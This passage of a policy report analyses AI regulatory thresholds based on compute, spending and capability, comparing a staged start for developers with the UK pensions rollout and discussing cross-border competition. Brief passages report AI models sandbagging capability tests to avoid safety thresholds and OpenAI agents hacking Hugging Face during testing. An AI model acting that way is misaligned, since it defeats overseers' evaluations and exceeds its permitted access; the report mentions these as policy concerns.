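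### The case for compute

A law has to identify risky models before people start using them. Compute is one of the few measures available that early, since test scores and user numbers come later. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer would usually know it would cross a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run began.

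Training compute has also been a fairly good predictor of what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that for years companies improved their models roughly predictably by scaling up training, so regulators could tell which companies were about to make an advance by watching who was buying the hardware. Because that hardware was expensive, rules based on compute did not reach small firms.

A big training run is also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But it is much easier to find out that a company owns a huge data centre than whether it used 8 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a particular model. Ansari found that the authorities in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical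 way to check them.

Erben and colleagues suggest making developers calculate training compute by both methods, protecting whistleblowers, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The last check would catch only large lies. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used test scores to estimate the compute behind models whose real figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

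### What training compute misses

A model can also become more capable by using more compute each time it answers a question, for instance by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers and picking the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can work on the problem for longer. None of the thresholds he reviews includes this compute. It would be difficult to include because it depends on what users ask for and how much they pay, so a developer can't calculate the total before release.

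More training compute no longer guarantees a better model either. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, but a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would still have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the better model.

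Better methods and better data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its writer, Anson Ho, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because many companies don't publish their training compute and the standard tests of ability soon become too easy.

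At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average across levels of ability, and about 16 from the median. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 3.2, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 6.8. That figure comes from the falling price of getting a given score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

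The differences matter a great deal for a fixed threshold. The table shows how much compute it would take in two years to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Sixtyfold | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

At the slowest rate, the later model would still just exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At the fastest rate, it would use too little compute for the EU to treat it even as a general-purpose model.

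Small developers may not get the full benefit of these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this holds at modern scales, a developer far below the threshold catches up more slowly than the averages suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

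Distillation helps small developers much more directly. Ho cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with about 3 per cent of the compute. The EU also leaves the largest part of the compute used in distillation out of its count.

Despite these problems, a compute threshold can still pick out the few most advanced models of the moment, though it can't mark a fixed level of danger for long. Erben and colleagues recommend using it only to identify the top 10 to 20 models, with a review twice a year. They suggest, as one option, keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run.

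### A fixed threshold as an accidental timetable

A compute threshold that lawmakers leave unchanged, like the EU's, works a little like a staged start, because smaller developers reach it one after another as their compute grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If three smaller developers were well behind xAI at that point, each at a different level below a fixed threshold, and all increased their compute fivefold a year, they would cross the threshold at different times.

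| Compute relative to Grok-3 in February 2025 | When the developer reaches 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| A tenth | August 2025 |
| A hundredth | January 2027 |
| A thousandth | June 2028 |

The last developer comes in a little over three years after xAI, or later still if it runs short of money.

These dates may be too late. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the developer in the middle row would have matched Grok-3 in about April 2026, using roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine months before it reached the threshold. If Grok-3 was capable enough to justify the duties, this developer's model would have been too.

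If a compute threshold rises with the largest training run, some developers may never reach it. For example, a developer that always uses a hundredth of the leader's compute would stay below a threshold set at a tenth of it. Lawmakers deciding whether to fix the threshold or let it rise are therefore choosing between something like a staged start and something like a permanent exemption, although they seldom discuss it in those terms.

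### How many models and companies

In a widely quoted forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025), Epoch AI estimated that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, hardware and training time, then assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they had been since 2010. It also ran the calculation with more cautious and more extreme assumptions.

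| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only publicly known "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users. It counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one model. Epoch AI warns that the true total could be four times as high for thresholds far below the largest training runs. This undercount is not yet a problem at 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could become one by 2030.

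It is too early to say whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI's own list of large models stops in mid-2025, by which time Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had numerical estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Newer evidence is vaguer. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the following months.

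For a regulator, the number of companies may matter more than the number of models. The 33 models on the list came from 12 companies, with 19 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At the same ratio, 30 models would mean about 11 companies, and 235 would mean about 85. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because established developers keep adding models to the list. Even 85 companies would be far fewer than the 1.3 million small employers in the British timetable, but each company could need months of expert attention.

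### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law applies to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that it should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A regulator would then not need to decide whether a fine-tuned version is a new model, or how to divide a teacher model's training compute among its student models.

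Many of the risks also arise at the level of the company rather than the individual model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that danger comes from the combination of software, hardware and the way a company makes decisions, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Auditors who tested only one model could miss poor security that would let someone steal all of the company's models. American laws already apply partly at the company level, because one training run above the compute threshold makes the whole company a frontier developer.

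Lawmakers would still need a way to decide which companies are large, and spending is a good candidate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A spending test includes that work, most of which is missed by counting only the compute used to train finished models. It would also cover the research lab in the earlier example, which has no revenue.

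Spending figures go out of date too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that paid for running models for customers rather than developing them, but it still shows how quickly a developer could reach the $10 billion over three years that the July FRONTIER Act requires for its top tier. If a smaller company's spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's has, it will go from $100 million a year to $1 billion in about 20 months.

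Casper and colleagues propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties, because developers can trade one for the other. Paying experts to write training data is expensive but uses no compute, while generating the data by machine is cheap but uses a lot of compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company can avoid a higher tier by staying below just one of the thresholds.

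The closest equivalent to a payroll count is the number of people who use a model. A study for the European Commission's research centre proposes this measure, known as reach, as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach suits widespread, everyday harms such as bad medical advice, where twice as many users means roughly twice as much harm, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which takes only one user. It is also zero for a model that a company does not release.

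The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would rather define frontier models by what they can do, and wants the US government's AI standards centre to keep the definition up to date. This definition comes closest to what lawmakers care about. But nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained, so a regulator would probably still want compute or spending as an early warning.

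### Staying just below the line

Companies respond to thresholds, and the best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

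Some of those firms may have been larger than they reported. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) compared different official records and concluded that under-reporting explained much of the drop. Under-reporting could be a bigger problem for AI rules based on training compute, because a false compute figure is harder to check than a false headcount.

An AI developer could stay below a threshold by ending a training run early. If it had planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ would keep it outside the American laws and probably make little difference to the model. But with compute growing fivefold a year, a developer that stayed at the threshold for a year would fall to a fifth of the compute of a rival that kept pace. Clustering just below the threshold is therefore more likely among developers approaching it than among the leaders, and most of those developers would eventually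 have to cross it to compete. Clustering would also be hard to detect from outside, because Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are too rough to distinguish 9.9 × 10²⁵ from 1.1 × 10²⁶.

Distilling a model from an unreleased teacher is a more attractive way to avoid the EU's threshold, because the model loses much less ability. American laws are harder to avoid this way, because a developer whose teacher took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train is already covered, however small the models it sells.

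Developers could also split work between companies to stay under a threshold. One firm might train a model halfway and a partner finish it, or a parent might put its AI research into a separate company with no revenue. The American revenue and spending tests include affiliates, so they cover the separate research company. Casper and colleagues would also treat firms in a formal partnership as a single developer, even if neither owns the other. Firms without a formal partnership could still avoid being counted together, for example if one released a half-trained model for anyone to use and another finished it.

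British employers had much less reason to try any of this, because a smaller payroll delayed their duties only briefly. A developer avoids the duties for as long as it stays below an AI threshold.

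## A staged timetable for AI developers, tested against its aims

Lawmakers could weaken AI developers' incentive to stay below a regulatory threshold by giving smaller developers a later start date instead of a lasting exemption, as British ministers did with employers. None of the AI laws and bills in Europe or the United States does this, so any such timetable is hypothetical. It is easiest to test if the same government regulates every developer and there are no foreign competitors.

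### An illustrative timetable

Suppose a law covers every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework, assess the risks of every new model, report serious incidents, and hire an independent auditor every year. The regulator sets each company's start date based on the company's total spending on AI development over the previous three years.

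| Developers | Spending over three years | Assumed number | Full duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | $10 billion or more | 5 | At once |
| Middle | $1 billion to $10 billion | 10 | After 12 months |
| Smallest | Less than $1 billion | 15 | After 24 months |

The figure of five is the rough estimate for the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act. The other two numbers are guesses, although the total is similar to the number of companies that the EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to, which was just over 30.

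Lawmakers would have to drop two features of the British timetable: counting size only once and making the newest employers start last. With a single count, a developer that spent $200 million in the year before the count, and then quadrupled its spending every year, would spend $3.2 billion in the second year after it while still waiting for its duties to begin. An annual count, like the one for derivatives, would move that developer to an earlier date. If the newest developers started last, a laboratory that raised billions of dollars the month after the count would wait longest, so new developers would need a date that reflects their spending.

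### How much changes during the wait

A café worker lost about the same amount for each year the pension duties were delayed, but the risk from delaying duties on AI developers grows as the compute needed for a given ability falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the fall at about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

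The pensions rollout took 64 months, or 5⅓ years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 350 (3 to the power of 5⅓) over that time. The table shows this fall for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the largest developers start.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 64 months |
|---|---|---|---|
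| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |

After 64 months, the capability takes less than 10²⁵ FLOP even at the slowest rate. A developer could then build the model without the law ever applying to it. At the sixfold rate, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites for modern models, the compute needed also falls below 10²⁵ FLOP before the 24-month timetable ends. Nobody knows whether such fast rates can last for five years, so the bottom right-hand figure is only a rough guide. The 12-month figures depend much less on whether they last.

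Developers also get more compute while they wait. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third, the ratio of the compute it has to the compute it needs grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's original model after about 10 months, and one with a hundredth after about 20. If these two are typical of the middle and smallest developers, each would reach the capability that justified the leader's duties a few months before its own duties began.

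The best evidence of how far behind other developers are comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The leading ones mostly come from companies that use less training compute than OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, reports a wider gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

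The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, so it may have stopped shrinking.

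These studies compare the leaders with the best open-weight model at the time. Most smaller developers are presumably further behind, but the law also has to work for the fastest of them. The estimated lags are all shorter than the 12 months that the middle developers would wait, and far shorter than 64 months.

The compute threshold could miss some of these models altogether. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the score of 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 needed about an eleventh of the compute and would fall outside the illustrative law.

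### Early coverage does not last

The timetable would cover the most important developers from its first day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained 58 per cent of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025. By comparison, large and medium-sized employers had 75 per cent of eligible workers in the UK pensions rollout.

But covering most models does not bring most of the benefit. If three-quarters of workers have a pension, those workers benefit whatever happens to the rest. If the five largest developers stop their models from helping people make biological weapons and a sixth does not, anyone who wants that help can get it from the sixth developer's model. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about voluntary audits, which they think could leave the public exposed to the industry's "weakest links".

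A developer could also do permanent damage before its start date. AISI points out that developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor how people use it, and that users can remove its safeguards. A finished model needs only a few chips to run, so many people could keep using their copies. If a middle developer released a dangerous open-weight model in month 11, the duties it took on in month 12 would not affect the copies people already had. By contrast, when a British employer started late, its staff missed some pension contributions, but the employer could in principle have paid them back.

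The timetable therefore achieves early coverage only while the developers still waiting remain well behind those already covered. On current evidence, they will stay that far behind for less than a year.

### Who needs the extra time

Most of the middle developers could afford to comply at once. If an annual audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), a developer that spends $2 billion over three years would pay 0.3 per cent of its yearly spending, and one that spends $40 million a year would pay 5 per cent. The larger developer has little need for a one-year delay, and the smaller one would still face the full cost after its two-year delay.

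Growth may make the audit easier to afford by then, and Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some auditing costs. They also warn that small start-ups unable to go through even a basic audit might give up on launching products. Reducing the cost of the audit would help such a company more than delaying it.

The regulator has a better claim to the extra time. Suppose supervision takes six expert evaluators for each of the largest developers, three for each mid-sized developer and one for each of the smallest. Starting all developers at once would require 75 evaluators in the first year. The staged start would require 30 in the first year, 60 in the second and 75 in the third. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, so it could manage the first year of the staged start but not a start for all developers at once.

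This is an advantage, though a smaller one than in pensions, because 40 per cent of the work arrives on the first day, whereas fewer than one in 200 British employers was in the large group that started first. The work would also keep growing after the last start date. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give median forecasts of 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, and warn that numbers like these could strain governments' ability to enforce the rules. A staged start gives a regulator time to recruit, but only if its budget also grows.

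### What five developers can teach a regulator

During a year in which only the largest developers had to comply, the regulator would probably find confusing forms, vague definitions and impractical deadlines. It could fix these before the duties reached anyone else, as the British authorities did with their online tools. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors who work with several companies can also notice patterns and pass on good practice. What they learn from the most advanced models may also help them assess less capable ones that later develop the same risks.

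Learning whether the duties made AI safer would be much harder, because the comparison would be between only five developers with duties and ten mid-sized ones without. Cribb and Emmerson had far more employers to compare, and their estimate for small employers was still imprecise.

Suppose three of those 15 had a serious incident in the first year, two with duties and one without. If incidents happened at random, at least two of the three would be among the five with duties about 24 per cent of the time, so the regulator could conclude very little. The comparison would also be unfair, because only the five have to report incidents, and the largest developers have more users and so more chances for an incident.

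Lessons from the largest developers may also apply poorly to the smallest, as happened in pensions. A company with thousands of staff can assign a team to its safety framework, but a start-up with 40 may give the job to an engineer who also trains the models. To test for this, the regulator could create its own version of the British test group by including two or three small developers in the first stage as volunteers. This would improve the timetable with little effort, although companies that volunteer are likely to be more careful than average.

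### Auditors are the strongest reason to wait

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations assessing the safety of frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time staff, including those at government institutes. Among the non-profits, METR had between 21 and 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If every frontier developer wanted the most thorough audit, these organisations could not meet the demand immediately. They could probably provide simpler audits fairly widely, with help from academics and security firms.

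Whether a staged start is necessary depends on how demanding the audit is. Suppose a thorough audit occupies 20 specialists for a year. Auditing all 30 developers would take 600 specialists, probably more than exist, while auditing the five largest would take 100. New audit firms would also know from the later dates when to expect more customers. As with NEST, however, the government might have to pay for some of the growth itself, because firms would have to train people before those customers' fees could cover the cost.

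A first stage with only five customers could also leave auditors dependent on each one for a large share of their income. In other industries, auditor independence rules often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's fees. An AI auditor that worked for all five of the largest developers, charged each the same and had no other income would get 20 per cent from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent. A longer first stage would prolong the period in which auditors have the most to lose by upsetting a client, unless they had other work or someone else paid them.

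### Four other designs

Lawmakers could pursue the same aims without delaying every duty for smaller developers. For example, a start-up that spends $100 million over three years might finish training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP 14 months after the law begins. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, this model would be about as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP when the law began.

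| Design | When the start-up must have an audit |
|---|---|
| Illustrative timetable | Month 24 |
| Light duties for all, with audits only for developers above $1 billion of spending | Never, unless its spending passes $1 billion |
| One start date for all, with audits added in month 18 | Month 18 |
| Duties triggered by capability tests | Month 14, if the tests detect the capability |
| Threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls threefold a year | Month 24 with yearly steps, month 15 with quarterly steps |

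**Light duties for all.** Every developer would report incidents and publish basic facts about its models from the first day, but only larger developers would need frameworks and audits. The July FRONTIER Act has roughly this structure. This approach gives the regulator some information about every company on the list, including those it would otherwise not hear from for two years, at a cost even a start-up can afford. But incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and a start-up's model could be as dangerous as a large developer's and never be audited. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds create sharp cutoffs. More tiers would make the jumps in duties smaller, and lawmakers could add a date when the heavier duties apply to everyone.

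**Phasing in the duties.** All developers would start together with frameworks and incident reports, and audits would follow once there were enough auditors. Britain's pension contribution rate rose in a similar way, for every employer at once. Every developer with a dangerous model would have some duties from the start, and no company would have to comply earlier than its rivals. But the developers with the most capable models would go without audits for as long as everyone else, and then all 30 developers would look for auditors in the same month.

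Government examiners could fill the gap. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have them examine every covered developer from the start. Private verifiers would join them for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, only after the government certifies that there is enough capacity for that risk. ARI admits that a healthy market of verifiers might never emerge, so its plan depends instead on the government hiring enough experts. That is easier for the "handful" of developers the plan covers than for 30.

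Under **a start triggered by tested capability**, a developer's duties would begin when its model passed a set level in, say, hacking or biology tests. This option comes closest to the purpose of the law. It would apply to the start-up in month 14 and to Kimi K2.5, however little compute they used, but not to a large developer whose model turned out to be weak. The idea is already familiar to the industry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that require stronger safeguards at certain levels of capability.

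However, a developer would not know its start date until it had partly trained and tested the model. It would also have a reason to test half-heartedly, and some models may deliberately underperform to avoid triggering a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Independent testers could reduce both problems, but few people can do this work, and most of them would also be needed for the audits. Requiring developers to submit only models trained above a low compute threshold could limit the work, but it would miss the occasional model that is highly capable despite using less compute.

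The law's compute threshold could fall on set dates, from 10²⁶ FLOP at the start to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Like a staging date, the schedule would let a small developer look up when a model of a given size would bring it under the law. It would also keep up with falling compute requirements, as Barnett argues a compute limit must. Frequent steps work better than yearly ones, since the start-up's model would stay below a yearly threshold for ten months.

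The main objection to lowering the threshold is the number of models it would cover. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. If the threshold fell to 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, it would cover 165, about twice as many as if it had stayed at 10²⁶. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes compute thresholds as intended to rise, so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable, but it would release models from the duties because leading developers had trained larger ones, even if the released models were as dangerous as before.

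Lawmakers would also have to guess how fast to lower the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly capability gains ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points on its scale. If the law cut the threshold to a third each year when it should have cut it to a sixth, the threshold would be four times too high after two years. The regulator could correct the schedule every year, but small developers would then be less sure when their duties would start.

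## What changes when developers compete across borders

The illustrative timetable was for developers all regulated by one government. The pension duty was close to that case, because most employers' competitors owed it too, but exporters were an exception. A furniture maker with 55 staff that sold mainly to Germany, for example, had rivals that would never owe the British duty. But at the 1 per cent rate, with £13,000 of earnings per worker in the contribution band, its contributions came to about £7,150 a year, which probably lost it few orders.

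An AI developer can train a model in Texas and immediately sell access to it in Paris. If only one country imposes safety duties, its developers might move away, keep their models out of that market, or fall behind foreign rivals that have no such duties. Those rivals might instead adopt the stricter rule everywhere, which would help the country that started first.

### Duties on developing and duties on selling

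A government can apply a duty to companies that develop models on its territory or to those that supply models to people there. Suppose the United States had to choose between the two.

| Company | Covered by a duty on developing in the US? | Covered by a duty on selling in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer selling at home | Yes | Yes |
| American developer selling only abroad | Yes | No |
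| American lab that releases nothing | Yes | No |
| Chinese developer selling in the US | No | Yes |
| Chinese developer selling only in China | No | No |

A duty on selling applies equally to American and Chinese companies in the American market, so it addresses much of the complaint about unfair competition. But it doesn't cover a lab that uses its models only internally, and models can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face during testing. A duty on developing covers that lab, but American companies then bear its cost in every country where they sell, while their Chinese rivals do not. A law can include both duties, though this makes it more complex.

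Open-weight models are hard to regulate under either approach. If a company in Hangzhou publishes a model's parameters online, an American duty on developing models does not apply to it. The EU treats even a free release as supplying its market, so the AI Act can legally apply. But if the company has no office, staff or revenue in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine, and it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

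Governments could instead put duties on the cloud companies that run such models for customers. That would cover a bank renting one from a data centre in Dublin, but not a criminal running one on a few private chips.

### Whether developers would move

There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law, perhaps because complying costs little compared with the chips a developer needs. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need up to 100,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, those chips alone cost $3 billion, which is 1,500 times the cost of the $2 million audit in the earlier example. American export controls also limit where a company can take its best chips.

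A company could still build its next data centre abroad, and over five years that might matter more than moving an existing one. But electricity, planning permission and the supply of chips probably affect that choice much more than the cost of an audit. Moving also wouldn't avoid a duty on selling the model, because that duty would apply wherever the company trained it.

Some American companies might respond to heavy duties by no longer training models. A cloud company, for example, could stop developing its own model and offer customers a Chinese open-weight one instead. The company would still be based in the United States, but the country would have one fewer developer.

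### Late and missing releases

Large companies have kept AI products out of Europe before. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. In September 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models excluded European companies and residents from the versions that could process images. Both cases were mainly about personal data, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to safety duties.

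Developers would probably not stay out of the EU for long, because they would lose too much in sales. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. It would lose about $333 million in sales for each month it delayed a release there. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be $600 million. If the developer thought a rushed release carried a one in ten chance of that fine, the expected loss would be $60 million, enough to justify waiting five or six days. A developer that feared a recall, or could not tell what the law required, might wait longer.

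### Eighteen days without two models

A US government order caused the most abrupt withdrawal of leading models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

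*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the order followed reports that Amazon's security researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, and it is unclear whether any outside party checked the original claim.

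The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then an Anthropic customer had sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The legal basis was doubtful because export law covers technology that leaves the country or passes to a foreigner. When someone in Paris types a question into Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the model stays on an American server.

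It is hard to show that foreign developers gained much from the gap. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described it as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Moonshot must have begun work on it long before June.

CSIS sees the directive as a sign that the administration's opposition to regulation has limits. Earlier that month, an executive order had set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. Rasser argues that without a standard process the government has only imprecise measures, and wants a law creating a review agency, with proportionate remedies and eventually mutual recognition between allies. Small British employers were due to get a letter about their pension duties a year in advance, whereas Anthropic received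 its order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to act immediately.

### When one country's rule spreads

Foreign companies sometimes follow one market's strict rule everywhere because it is cheaper than making two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It should be fairly strong for testing, since a developer usually sells the same model worldwide and only has to test it once, but weaker for paperwork, because a developer can send a document to the EU's AI Office without showing it to anyone else.

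Several large American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is consistent with the Brussels effect, but no Chinese developer was among the signatories in August 2025. Lawmakers may also have copied companies' existing practices more than companies have copied EU rules. CSIS finds that laws and bills on both sides of the Atlantic include safety frameworks, risk assessments and plans to reduce risks, as do the voluntary commitments that 20 companies made in Seoul in 2024. It also observes that the American bills that passed were the modest ones, which resembled what companies already did.

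South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies mainly according to where AI is used, so it covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. An American developer that already meets California's rules would have little extra to do. But an unwilling company has little reason to comply, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

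China also regulates its AI developers. Under measures that the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued in 2023, companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. Lawfare describes registration as a condition of survival for Chinese companies. They must filter their training data and test their models against a list of 31 risks, many of which concern political speech. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on LessWrong, calls these rules far more onerous than American or European rules on catastrophic risk.

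So Chinese developers have compliance costs too, but for duties that do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The measures cover services for the public in China, so they do little to restrain a model that a Chinese company releases only abroad. The LessWrong post argues that Beijing could easily require Western-style safety frameworks as well, and has good reason to, because a global catastrophe would hurt Chinese people too. Since Beijing can enforce 31 rules on content, it could presumably also enforce a few on weapons.

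### Money matters less than time

Publishing a framework and paying for tests costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation might add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of a training run. At 2 per cent, American companies that could otherwise train models ten times as big as China's best could still train models about 9.8 times as big. Compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, so that loss equals four to five days of growth.

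The estimate is rough, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also predicts that compliance will cost a small fraction of development. Companies' accounts support this too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, spending $100 million a year on compliance would add about 0.25 per cent to its computing bill. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for California's higher tier, would spend 0.4 per cent of it on the $2 million audit.

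Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that whether the argument holds depends on how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make safe and how much regulation slows companies down. The last condition matters most here. If the rules added 20 per cent to the cost of training instead of 2, the tenfold advantage would shrink to 8.3-fold, a loss worth about 41 days.

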